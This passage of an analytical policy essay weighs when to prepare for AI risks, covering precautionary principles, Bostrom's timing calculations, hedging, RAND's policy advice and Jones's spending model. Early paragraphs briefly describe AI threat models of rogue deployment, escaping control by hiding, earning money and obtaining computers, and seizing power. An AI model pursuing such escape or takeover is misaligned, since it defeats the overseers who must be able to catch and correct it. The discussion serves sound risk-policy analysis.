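Several of these dangers could arrive before general AI does, so its arrival is the wrong date to plan around. The LEAP experts' central date for general AI was 2050, but o3 matched the virologists on a test in April 2025. A health minister who waited for general AI before looking into that result would have been 25 years late. The result turned out not to mean that novices could make viruses, but the minister could only have learned that by asking somebody to check.

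Transformer cites a better question from the policy researcher Helen Toner, who suggests talking about "timelines till things get crazy". Even that may be too broad, because different dangers will arrive at different times. DNA companies need to screen orders before AI can give novices substantial help with lab work, and a second trial like the one with 153 people would show how close that is. AI companies need to be able to catch their own agents before those agents can make a rogue deployment robust, and METR's repeated assessments provide evidence of how close that is. Meeting either deadline doesn't require anyone to define general AI or agree on when it will come.

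Loss of control is the main risk that depends on general AI, though probably not in every form. Transformer lists it among the risks that do, but METR thought small rogue deployments plausible in early 2026, when no system was close to general by the stricter definitions. An AI would need much less ability to escape control for a weekend than to escape for good. A permanent escape would require it to hide, earn money and obtain computers for years, while opposed by governments and companies with powerful AI of their own.

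An AI only slightly better than people would have a hard time seizing power. AlexMennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, considers what would happen if AI became good at seizing power before it became good at designing better AI. Its advantage over people would be smaller and grow more slowly than in an intelligence explosion, so people would be more likely to foresee the danger and contain it. Several rival AI systems would probably gain power at around the same time, which would create other problems but make a sudden takeover by one of them less likely.

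In 2017 AI could not yet design AI well, so AlexMennen could reasonably suppose that this might be one of the last abilities it gained. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI has since begun to speed up AI research. That makes it less likely that AI design will come last, which would have been the safer order. If AI can improve AI long before it can outwit governments, its remaining abilities could follow quickly, and the gap between the first dangerous systems and superhuman ones could shrink from years to months.

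For loss of control, then, the date to watch is when AI can do most of the work of AI research. Companies have set thresholds to warn them when this point is near. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

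## If the date is unknown, should preparation start now?

Not knowing when AI will become dangerous gives a minister no reason either to relax or to panic.

### Relaxing and panicking

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that because we have no idea how AI will go, it will be fine. For years people reasoned this way about when AI would arrive, although an event with an unknown date can happen soon. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought describes a mayor whose town lies next to a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting within a year. The mayor carries on as usual because the experts admit that it may not erupt.

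Alexander was answering the economist Tyler Cowen. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) recommends "radical agnosticism" about where AI will lead, because nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels foresaw their effects on the world. He also thinks long arguments about the future tend to become pessimistic, since a disaster is easier to describe than all the ways a society might cope.

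Alexander considers three arguments for not worrying in the face of uncertainty, and tests each on the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The first is that no major invention has killed everyone, so the chance of extinction must be tiny. But somebody could instead count the times a cleverer human species replaced an earlier one, and conclude that the chance is close to 100%. That count is doubtful too, since some of those species may have evolved into the next. The second argument is that extinction is only one possibility among a hundred. By that logic, thinking of more harmless reasons for the starship's visit would make it safer. The third is that an unproven danger can be treated as zero. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet done the study.

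Alexander's own rule, to give a statement a 50% chance when we know nothing about it, isn't much better. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't all have a 50% chance. But he doesn't apply the rule to AI, and his estimate of a 33% chance of extinction rests on other arguments.

Cowen also has a better argument, which doesn't depend on ignorance. When people ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, he replies that nobody can stay on the ground. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so Americans may as well get the benefits of AI, and get them before China does. He expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, which seems inconsistent with his view that nobody can make such forecasts. But he is arguing against people who want to halt AI. He supports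 work on preventing misalignment and has funded some of it. He and Alexander mostly agree on whether to start preparing.

Planning only for the earliest possible date is a gamble on that date, even if it feels cautious. A government that assumed the worst, that superhuman AI would arrive next year, would see no point in a treaty that takes ten years or in training a new generation of inspectors. It would drop all its slow preparations and be unprepared if superhuman AI arrived in 2040 instead.

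In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell imagines a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sending back an out-of-office reply. The 20-year spread would not be a good reason to wait. Waiting is riskier with general AI, because it comes with no guarantee of 30 years' notice. People are also building it, so they can influence what arrives and when, as well as prepare for it.

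### Weak and strong precaution

A precautionary principle calls for protective action before anyone has proved that a serious harm will occur. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces the idea partly to cases like asbestos. Regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease, and by then it was often too late to prevent the damage.

The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a United Nations statement on the environment. It bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a much stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It calls for precautions even when the link between cause and effect is not fully established, and it puts the burden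 of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

The case for preparing now needs only the weak version of the precautionary principle, under which the lack of an agreed date, like the lack of "full scientific certainty", is no reason to delay. The strong version would change far more. For instance, METR's reviewers judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low but the company's evidence inadequate. That is a reason to collect better evidence under the weak version, but the strong version might have required Anthropic to withdraw the models until it had adequate evidence.

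In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls weak versions of the precautionary principle sensible. He objects to strong versions because every choice carries some risk, including the choice to regulate, so a rule against all unproven risks forbids everything. A ban on medical AI, for example, could prevent a terrible mistake but also a cure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual reply is that most precautionary principles apply only to severe harms, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal.

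Sunstein has also called the weak versions of the precautionary principle trivial, since everybody already accepts them. But the history of asbestos suggests that people accept them more readily in theory than in practice, as does opposition to all AI regulation on the grounds that general AI may be decades off.

### Four conditions for preparing for the worst

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein proposes a stronger rule for a narrower class of dangers, for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate how much a small chance of an enormous loss should matter to them. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and help only in the distant future. And in some cases nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein suggests that AI may be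 such a case. He asks on what basis anybody could put the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years at 10% rather than 60%.

One way to choose without probabilities is "maximin": look at the worst outcome of each option and pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example. Under option A you will either receive $100 or be shot, and under option B you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B looks wise. But maximin would also have you turn down an excellent chance of wealth to avoid a slightly worse slap. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

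1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
2. The people deciding care little about what they could gain by taking the risk.
3. The risky option could have an unacceptable outcome.
4. The feared outcome is realistic.

AI only partly meets the condition that probabilities be unknown, because estimates exist, from the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 to Alexander's 33%. Sunstein calls this "bounded" uncertainty, where we know the range but not where the true probability falls within it. He thinks it is far more common than pure uncertainty. AI clearly meets the condition that some outcomes be unacceptable, since the possible outcomes include billions of deaths.

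On realism, Hopster (2021) warns against taking precautions for a catastrophe merely because someone can imagine it, and notes that another philosopher calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". A chatbot taking over the world next week would not meet the requirement, but an AI catastrophe some time this century does, because even the superforecasters put the chance at about 2%.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A permanent ban on advanced AI falls far short of it, because people care a great deal about what AI might do for their health and income. Sunstein makes the same point about any attempt to eliminate AI's worst cases altogether. But training government staff to test AI models or screening orders for synthetic DNA does not deprive anyone of a cancer treatment. Gardiner's conditions therefore have to be applied to each measure separately, and they support a good deal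 of preparation but not a permanent ban.

Critics object that a rule limited to cheap precautions is trivial, because anyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. Sunstein thinks the interesting cases are the expensive ones, and there he finds maximin much less attractive. He imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spends heavily to eliminate even one of them, it may have nothing left to prevent an extremely bad harm that it knows has a 90% chance of happening. He also points out that writers on maximin picked nuclear power and genetically modified crops as model cases for extreme caution, and that both choices now look badly out of date. Treating AI as such a case could look just as out of date in thirty years.

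His alternative is to compare how bad the worst cases are with what the precautions would cost, which regulators can often do without knowing the probabilities. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it. He considers strong protective measures reasonable, for AI as for pandemics, when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If we end up taking too many precautions, he says, "well, so be it". He dismisses that possibility too quickly, because excessive precautions can also kill people.

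### What delay costs

Nick Bostrom's earlier work led many people to worry about superintelligence, and many of them were surprised when he argued for building it fairly soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom argues that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

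His simplest calculation assumes that the average person now alive has 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and the average person would live another 1,400 years or so. If it went badly, everyone would die at once. With x as the chance that it goes badly, building it immediately raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

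Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while research makes it safer. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his formula gives a best wait of about eight months. A year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year, so the two effects nearly cancel. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is a little over nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19%. The best wait is short when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and also when it is very fast, because most of the risk is soon removed.

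The 2.5% annual death rate is too high. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. Bostrom's models overstate early deaths more than threefold because they give everyone the same chance of dying every year, whereas most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. With 0.75% in the formula, the best wait for a 20% risk rises from eight months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since today's population will die faster as it ages, but the best wait is still much closer to ten years than to eight months.

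This matters less in Bostrom's more elaborate models. When he cut the death rate drastically in one of them, the best waiting times grew only moderately, partly because that model counts each later year of life for 3% less than the one before. In these models, safety research goes fastest just after general AI first exists, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore advises reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

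The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's argument reckless. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, so his calculation gives no weight to the loss of every future generation. Haggstrom also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks that a solid majority of the world should consent before anyone takes the risk. Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves out future generations and says that the paper does not support any particular policy on its own. A reply in the comments on LessWrong's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* defends the approach as one component of a wider moral view. That defense is fair, but the calculation can't settle how much risk to take with the future, because it leaves out the people who would live in it.

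In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a much longer wait, delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and forcing companies to be more open, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028 and end nearly all deaths at once, which is a generous assumption, the 12-year delay would lead to about 740 million deaths, or 9% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than nine percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 33% could easily believe the delay would lower it that much, but someone who puts it below 1% could not.

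These calculations are about delaying AI, and most preparation doesn't delay it. Bostrom's late pause depends on preparation, because somebody must know how to test the new system. Two rival countries that agreed to pause together would also need inspectors to check that each other's largest data centres were idle. An official could accept every number in Bostrom's paper and still have good reason to start training those inspectors now.

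However, some measures do slow AI, such as taxes on data centres or limits on chip exports. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another. Work may move to secret or military projects. If companies keep making better chips during the pause, AI may advance dangerously fast when it ends.

### A worked example of lead time

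Suppose there is a 20% chance that general AI arrives within 5 years, 25% that it arrives in years 5 to 10, 10% in years 10 to 15, and 45% that it arrives later or never. These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast, though they are close to Ord's. Suppose also that a government is considering a safety programme that takes ten years to complete.

If it begins now, the programme is ready in time as long as AI takes more than ten years, which has a probability of 10% + 45% = 55%. If it waits five years to see what happens, the programme is ready in year 15, and the probability falls to 45%. Call the loss that a finished programme would avert L, and the extra cost of starting five years early C. Starting now pays if

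0.10 × L > C

or, in words, if a tenth of the loss averted is more than the cost of the early start.

The 10% is the chance that AI arrives between the two possible finishing dates. Somebody who was sure that AI would come either before 2030 or after 2060 would gain nothing by starting this programme early. The case for an early start is strongest when the date is uncertain, especially when much of the probability falls just after the earliest date the programme could finish.

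The table changes one assumption at a time. Where a five-year period has to be divided, arrival is assumed to be equally likely at any point in it.

| Assumption | Ready in time if begun now | Ready in time if begun in five years | Starting now pays if L is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 55% | 45% | 10 times C |
| The programme takes only five years | 80% | 55% | 4 times C |
| There is an even chance that the first five years' work proves useless | 50% | 45% | 20 times C |
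| There is a one in ten chance that starting early ruins the programme | 49.5% | 45% | About 22 times C |
| People who wait can do the job in seven years | 55% | 51% | 25 times C |
| Half-finished work gives half the protection | 79% (average protection) | 59% (average protection) | 5 times C |

Useless early work weakens the case for starting now but doesn't reverse it, provided that a catastrophe would be far worse than some wasted salaries. Harmful early work can reverse it, for example if a government rushes through a bad law that it then can't replace. If the chance of ruining the programme that way were above 18%, waiting would give better odds (0.82 × 55% is about 45%), even if starting early were free.

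Waiting is also better if it makes the work much faster. If people could do the whole job in five years once they had seen more advanced AI, they would finish in year 10 either way. Bostrom makes this kind of argument when he claims that safety research speeds up once the real system exists. It applies well to research on how to control a particular AI, but much less to treaties, since negotiations don't speed up when one side builds a frightening system.

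A ten-year programme started now would still have a 45% chance of being too late, so a government that relied on a single such programme would be preparing badly whenever it began.

### Keeping options open

The best argument for waiting is that we learn as we go. Sunstein observes that problems often begin in ignorance, become uncertain, and end up as ordinary risks with known odds. American guidance in force until 2023 told regulators to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, though it also warned that delay has costs. But the same lack of data makes those costs hard to estimate. Ord thinks the uncertainty about AI dates probably won't clear up until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be left.

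Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how big or likely it is, they should pay something now to be able to prevent it later. He likens this to buying a financial option, which gives the buyer the right to make a trade later without the duty to make it.

Inspectors could verify a pause in AI development by checking that data centres were idle. Suppose training them costs 1 unit, a pause costs 20, and there is a one in ten chance that AI turns out to be so dangerous that a pause would avert a loss of 50. Pausing today would cost 20 and avert a loss of only 5 on average, so it isn't worthwhile. But a government with trained inspectors can wait and pause only if the danger proves real. That option is worth 0.1 × (50 − 20) = 3 on average, three times the cost of training the inspectors.

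An option is useless if the warning comes too late to use it. In this example, the inspectors are worth training only if there is more than a one in three chance that the warning arrives in time and the government acts on it. Yudkowsky doubted that people would ever agree that general AI was near, and anyone who shares his doubts has reason to rely less on options and more on measures that work without a warning.

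The word "irreversible" also needs care, because both releasing AI and delaying it can cause irreversible losses. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. A company can't recall an AI model once it has published the files, and nobody can revive a patient who died waiting for a drug that AI would have found. Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. He compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who always intends to jump in, but not just yet. An expiry date on each restriction would at least force people to decide again whether to keep it.

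### Hedging against early and late dates

Ord advises hedging, which means putting more effort into the possibility that AI comes soon than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. He strongly recommends this to governments, universities and civil society. He is less sure that people who already work on AI safety need this advice, and suspects that some of them have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early dates.

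Ord gives writing a book as a counterexample. He estimates that it takes about five years from planning a book to the point, a year or so after publication, when readers start to act on it. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared that general AI was too close. He now often meets people working on these risks who say that the book inspired them. AI governance, another of his examples, was barely a field when Allan Dafoe described it to him ten years ago. It now has hundreds of practitioners whom many governments want to hire.

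The 80% comes from Ord's own forecast. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo gave about a 28% chance that AI as good as top experts would arrive before the end of January 2029. By late November 2026, he gave more than a 50% chance that something very similar would arrive before 2029. On that newer forecast, a book begun now would lose more than half its value. Ord also concedes that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which is a reason for quick, direct work. He guesses that if somebody's best project would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best about half the time after they allowed for AI's arrival. This modest claim holds even if his dates are a few years too late.

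If general AI arrives late, it will also arrive in a different world. By 2035 the United States will have a president from the term after next, today's leading AI companies may have gone bankrupt, and China may make the best chips. Ord therefore wants slow projects to rely less on who is in charge today. For example, a training programme for inspectors would survive most of these changes, but even one of them might end a private understanding with the heads of three companies.

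### Which policies depend on the date?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND paper, separates government policies that are useful whenever general AI arrives from those that make sense only if it arrives at certain times. Technical expertise inside government, the ability to test AI systems, and regular talks between countries are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Governments that impose aggressive safety requirements soon are assuming that general AI is close, while those that wait to see what happens to jobs are assuming that it isn't. RAND wants governments to admit when a policy rests on such an assumption, and to review it as evidence comes in.

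It also matches each kind of policy to the evidence that should prompt it.

| Kind of policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When an AI shows a dangerous ability in tests, before release | A model that can help to design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists |
| Support for research and industry | All the time | Research programmes and skilled workers take years to develop |
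| Help for workers | When job losses or falling wages appear, with the machinery ready in advance | Governments can measure these effects, but new benefit systems take years to set up |

RAND advises planning for security on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous ability would be far worse than building a testing system too early. It doesn't extend this advice to every kind of policy. Badly designed rules can protect big companies from small competitors and hold back AI tools that defenders need, and nobody can count the inventions that a rule prevented. RAND also warns that people can justify almost any amount of spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

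The middle row of the table is less neutral than it looks. If faster AI progress is dangerous, a subsidy for computing infrastructure brings the danger closer, so it isn't equally good for every possible arrival date. RAND takes American leadership in AI as a goal, but the AI Futures Project wants superintelligence held back until 2040 and would be unlikely to count such subsidies among the policies that are safe whatever happens.

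RAND suggests reassessing the assumption that general AI is far off when certain things happen, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks or substantially automating more than half of AI research. But it advises against treating any indicator as a "trip wire" that sets off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached the ceiling of tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. RAND attributes this partly to people being unable to specify good thresholds in advance and then disagreeing about what it means when AI crosses one.

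That is a sound reason not to write an automatic ban into law. But this is also how governments ignored every previous signal, and a trigger that leads only to another discussion may be ignored too. As a middle course, the law could require a decision without specifying what it should be. When AI crossed the threshold, a minister would have to publish a response, with reasons, by a set date.

RAND admits that many of the preparations it recommends would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines, and says that governments should begin at once and favour whatever they can do quickly. Under the illustrative numbers, a ten-year programme begun today has a 45% chance of being too late, compared with about 4% for a measure that takes one year, such as a law on screening DNA orders.

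## How much weight should AI risk get against other priorities?

A law on screening DNA orders costs a government very little. Testing institutes, inspectors and long research programmes cost more, and they need skilled people who could otherwise work on vaccines or arms control. A finance minister who accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe still has to decide how much to spend on preventing one and what to cut.

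### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

People who compare causes for a living, mostly at charities, tend to ask how large a problem is (scale), how much of it extra effort would solve (tractability), and how little effort goes into it already (neglectedness). The three multiply together:

(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

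The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

Neglectedness matters because the best projects usually get funded first. Donors give roughly $45 million a year to reduce the dangers of nuclear weapons and roughly $1.8 billion to reduce those of AI. Another $10 million would increase nuclear funding by 22% but AI funding by only about 0.6%. If a 1% increase solves the same share of either problem, the $10 million would solve 40 times as large a share of the nuclear problem.

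These risks differ much less in scale than in existing funding. In 2022, the superforecasters estimated that nuclear weapons were only five times as likely to cause a catastrophe as engineered pathogens, with AI in between. For a donor choosing among the three, differences in funding can easily outweigh differences in risk.

### Is AI risk still neglected?

Around 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022. By 2025 there were roughly 1,100, about 600 of them in technical research and the rest in policy and other work. The field is still very small, but its funding has grown much faster than its staff. Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more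 than $1 billion in 2026. *AI safety funder bulletin* gives figures for eleven funders that total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of those figures are guesses from public information, and some of the money is counted twice because one funder gave it to another.

| | AI | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | About $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026 | About $45 million a year | From Coefficient Giving alone, $65 million in 2025 and over $150 million so far in 2026 |
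| Governments | Testing institutes and new laws | About $2.3 billion a year from the US for arms control, safeguards and threat reduction | Vaccine programmes and disease surveillance, mostly set up for natural outbreaks |
| Main shortage | Skilled people | Money | Skilled people and defences against unfamiliar pathogens |

The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, still calls the problem "very neglected" and contrasts it with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year spent on fighting climate change. That comparison isn't very informative, since much of the climate money goes to investments like solar farms that also earn a return. AI safety no longer looks poorly funded among charitable causes, because its donors will probably give more this year than GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to save lives in poor countries. GiveWell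 committed $418 million in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion this year, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

Nuclear risk looks much more neglected by donors. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* puts charitable funding at about $45 million a year worldwide, with less than half going to the work most relevant to preventing a catastrophe. The MacArthur Foundation, once the largest funder, left the field in 2020, and other donors have not fully replaced its money. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a group of foundations gave $5.4 million to 12 projects chosen from nearly 500 applications. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* says the promising proposals totaled more than $68 million,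 so about 92% of that amount went unfunded. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired a week after the awards. Longview raises money for this work and so has a reason to stress the shortage, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Governments spend heavily on nuclear weapons, but mostly on building and maintaining them rather than on reducing the danger they pose. *US leads record rise in spending on nuclear arsenals, campaign group says* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports an estimate by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons that the nine nuclear states spent $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025, 19% more than in 2024.

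So the next million dollars from a donor may well do more good in nuclear policy than in AI safety, but that may not be true of the next capable person. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* adds that filling the remaining gaps means working out which organisations should exist and recruiting people to run them, which takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after first talking to its founder. Moving that fast makes sense if general AI may be two years away, but it also makes it more likely that some of the money will achieve nothing.

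Tractability is the hardest of the three criteria to judge, and it differs by danger. For AI-assisted epidemics, the biosecurity experts estimated that safeguards and DNA screening could remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Nobody can offer a similar figure for loss of control. Some sceptics argue that a technology can't be made safe before it exists. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2015, because researchers can study agents that have broken into real organisations. They don't yet know whether what they learn will apply to much stronger systems.

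### What would removing the risk be worth?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to answer the finance minister's question with standard economics. He starts from the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies use when they set safety rules. This figure reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, not what they would accept in exchange for their lives.

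If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, removing that risk is worth up to

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

per person, paid once. That is more than a year of American output per person, which Jones puts at about $85,000.

The same calculation can be done with a much lower risk estimate. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 comes to about 0.05% per decade if spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022. (They wouldn't have spread it evenly, since most expected general AI to come late.) At 0.05% per decade, the calculation gives $5,000. No realistic programme would remove the whole risk, so the table also shows the value of removing a tenth of it.

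| Chance that AI kills everyone | Value per person of removing all of it | Value per person of removing a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.05% | $5,000 | $500 |

Even at the smallest figure, $500 each, 340 million Americans should be willing to pay a total of $170 billion, but only if that would reduce the risk by a tenth. Spread over ten years, this is $17 billion a year, about nine times what donors worldwide expect to give in 2026.

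This calculation doesn't always justify more spending. For someone who puts the risk at one in a million, removing a tenth of it is worth $1 a person, or $340 million across the United States, so that person should conclude that AI safety already gets too much money.

### Jones's model and its results

To get from this sum to a budget, Jones has to assume how well spending works. In his model people divide their income over a period, normally ten years, between ordinary consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction that comes at the end of it. In the main case the risk starts at 1%, and no amount of money can remove more than half. Spending one full year's GDP removes half of the removable part, a second year's GDP removes half of what is left, and so on:

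risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)ᵍ

where g is the total spent, measured in years of GDP. The best policy balances the consumption that people give up against the value of the lives they expect to save. Jones counts only people now alive.

In the model, optimal spending on reducing AI risk is 15.8% of GDP every year. It falls to 8.3% with a starting risk of 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including a starting risk between zero and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It was zero in about a third of them, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective, and at least 1% in 65% of them. For the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Jones told Gilson in an interview that the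 right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Jones defends the size of these numbers by comparing them with the response to Covid-19. The United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of its GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4% was the ideal amount.

But the percentages don't fit the sum he starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. In the model, this cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life, or a quarter of the cost. The mismatch in the March 2025 draft seems to come from its units, because he uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls but weighs only one year's cost against the value of a life. If all ten years count as a cost, the main case supports no spending at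 all, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

A rougher estimate in the same paper holds up better. Jones supposes that if everyone spent 1% more on reducing the risk, the risk would fall by at least 0.01% of its current level. An average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption, so the share of income to spend is roughly

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

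Spread over ten years, that cost is 0.18% a year, or about $56 billion for the United States. This is far below the 8% in the simulations, but about thirty times what donors worldwide will give in 2026.

Both estimates depend on a guess about how much risk a given amount of spending would remove. Jones's main case assumes that removing a quarter of the risk takes a full year of national output, which is far more than any screening law or testing institute costs. If the first few measures are cheap and work well, they are worth funding even at a risk of 0.05%, but even a risk of 1% wouldn't justify measures that don't work. A government would therefore learn more from studying which safety measures work than from another survey on the probability of extinction.

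### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't use numbers like 1% or 0.05% in their calculations, because forecasters have no good way to justify them to a sceptic. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen. But extinction caused by AI has no past cases and no comparable theory, so forecasters rely on judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the estimates of a fairly worried AI expert (at the 75th percentile) and a fairly unworried superforecaster (at the 25th) differed by a factor of at least 100.

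A forecaster's good track record is also weak evidence that their estimates for rare disasters are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster vastly overstates the probability of rare disasters, yet telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another.

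Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Stopping companies from publishing open models, for example, would harm everyone who benefits from them, and the government would owe those people a better reason than a forecaster's hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

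Narayanan and Kapoor are right to doubt the precision of the numbers. The 8.1% in Jones's simulations depends largely on his choice to draw the risk from between zero and 2%, and he has no data to show that this range is correct. But assuming a low risk because the numbers are unreliable would repeat the safe uncertainty fallacy. Without a track record, an estimate of one in a million is as hard to support as an estimate of 1%. A commenter on their essay pointed out that they themselves predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also a forecast about something without precedent.

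The political argument is stronger against bans than against government spending. Governments routinely spend taxpayers' money on the basis of contested judgements. The United States plans to spend about $946 billion on its nuclear forces over the next decade, according to Longview Philanthropy, although nobody can give a well-founded probability of the nuclear war those forces are supposed to deter. A minister who won't put a number on AI risk still has to make a judgement about it, because spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is very small or the money would be wasted.

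### Tiny probabilities and uncertain ones

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about reasoning that resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal life makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction would also prevent vast numbers of future people from existing, almost any chance of averting it seems to outweigh every other priority. A one in a trillion chance of saving 10¹⁶ future lives saves 10,000 lives on average, so it would take priority over a certain rescue of 1,000 people from a flood. Anyone could use this reasoning to win a budget dispute by assuming a larger future population.

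A 1% risk of AI catastrophe, or even a 0.05% risk, is far larger than the one-in-a-trillion chances that are a real problem for some arguments about the distant future. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road crash is about 1%, and people don't treat the case for safer roads as a Pascal's wager.

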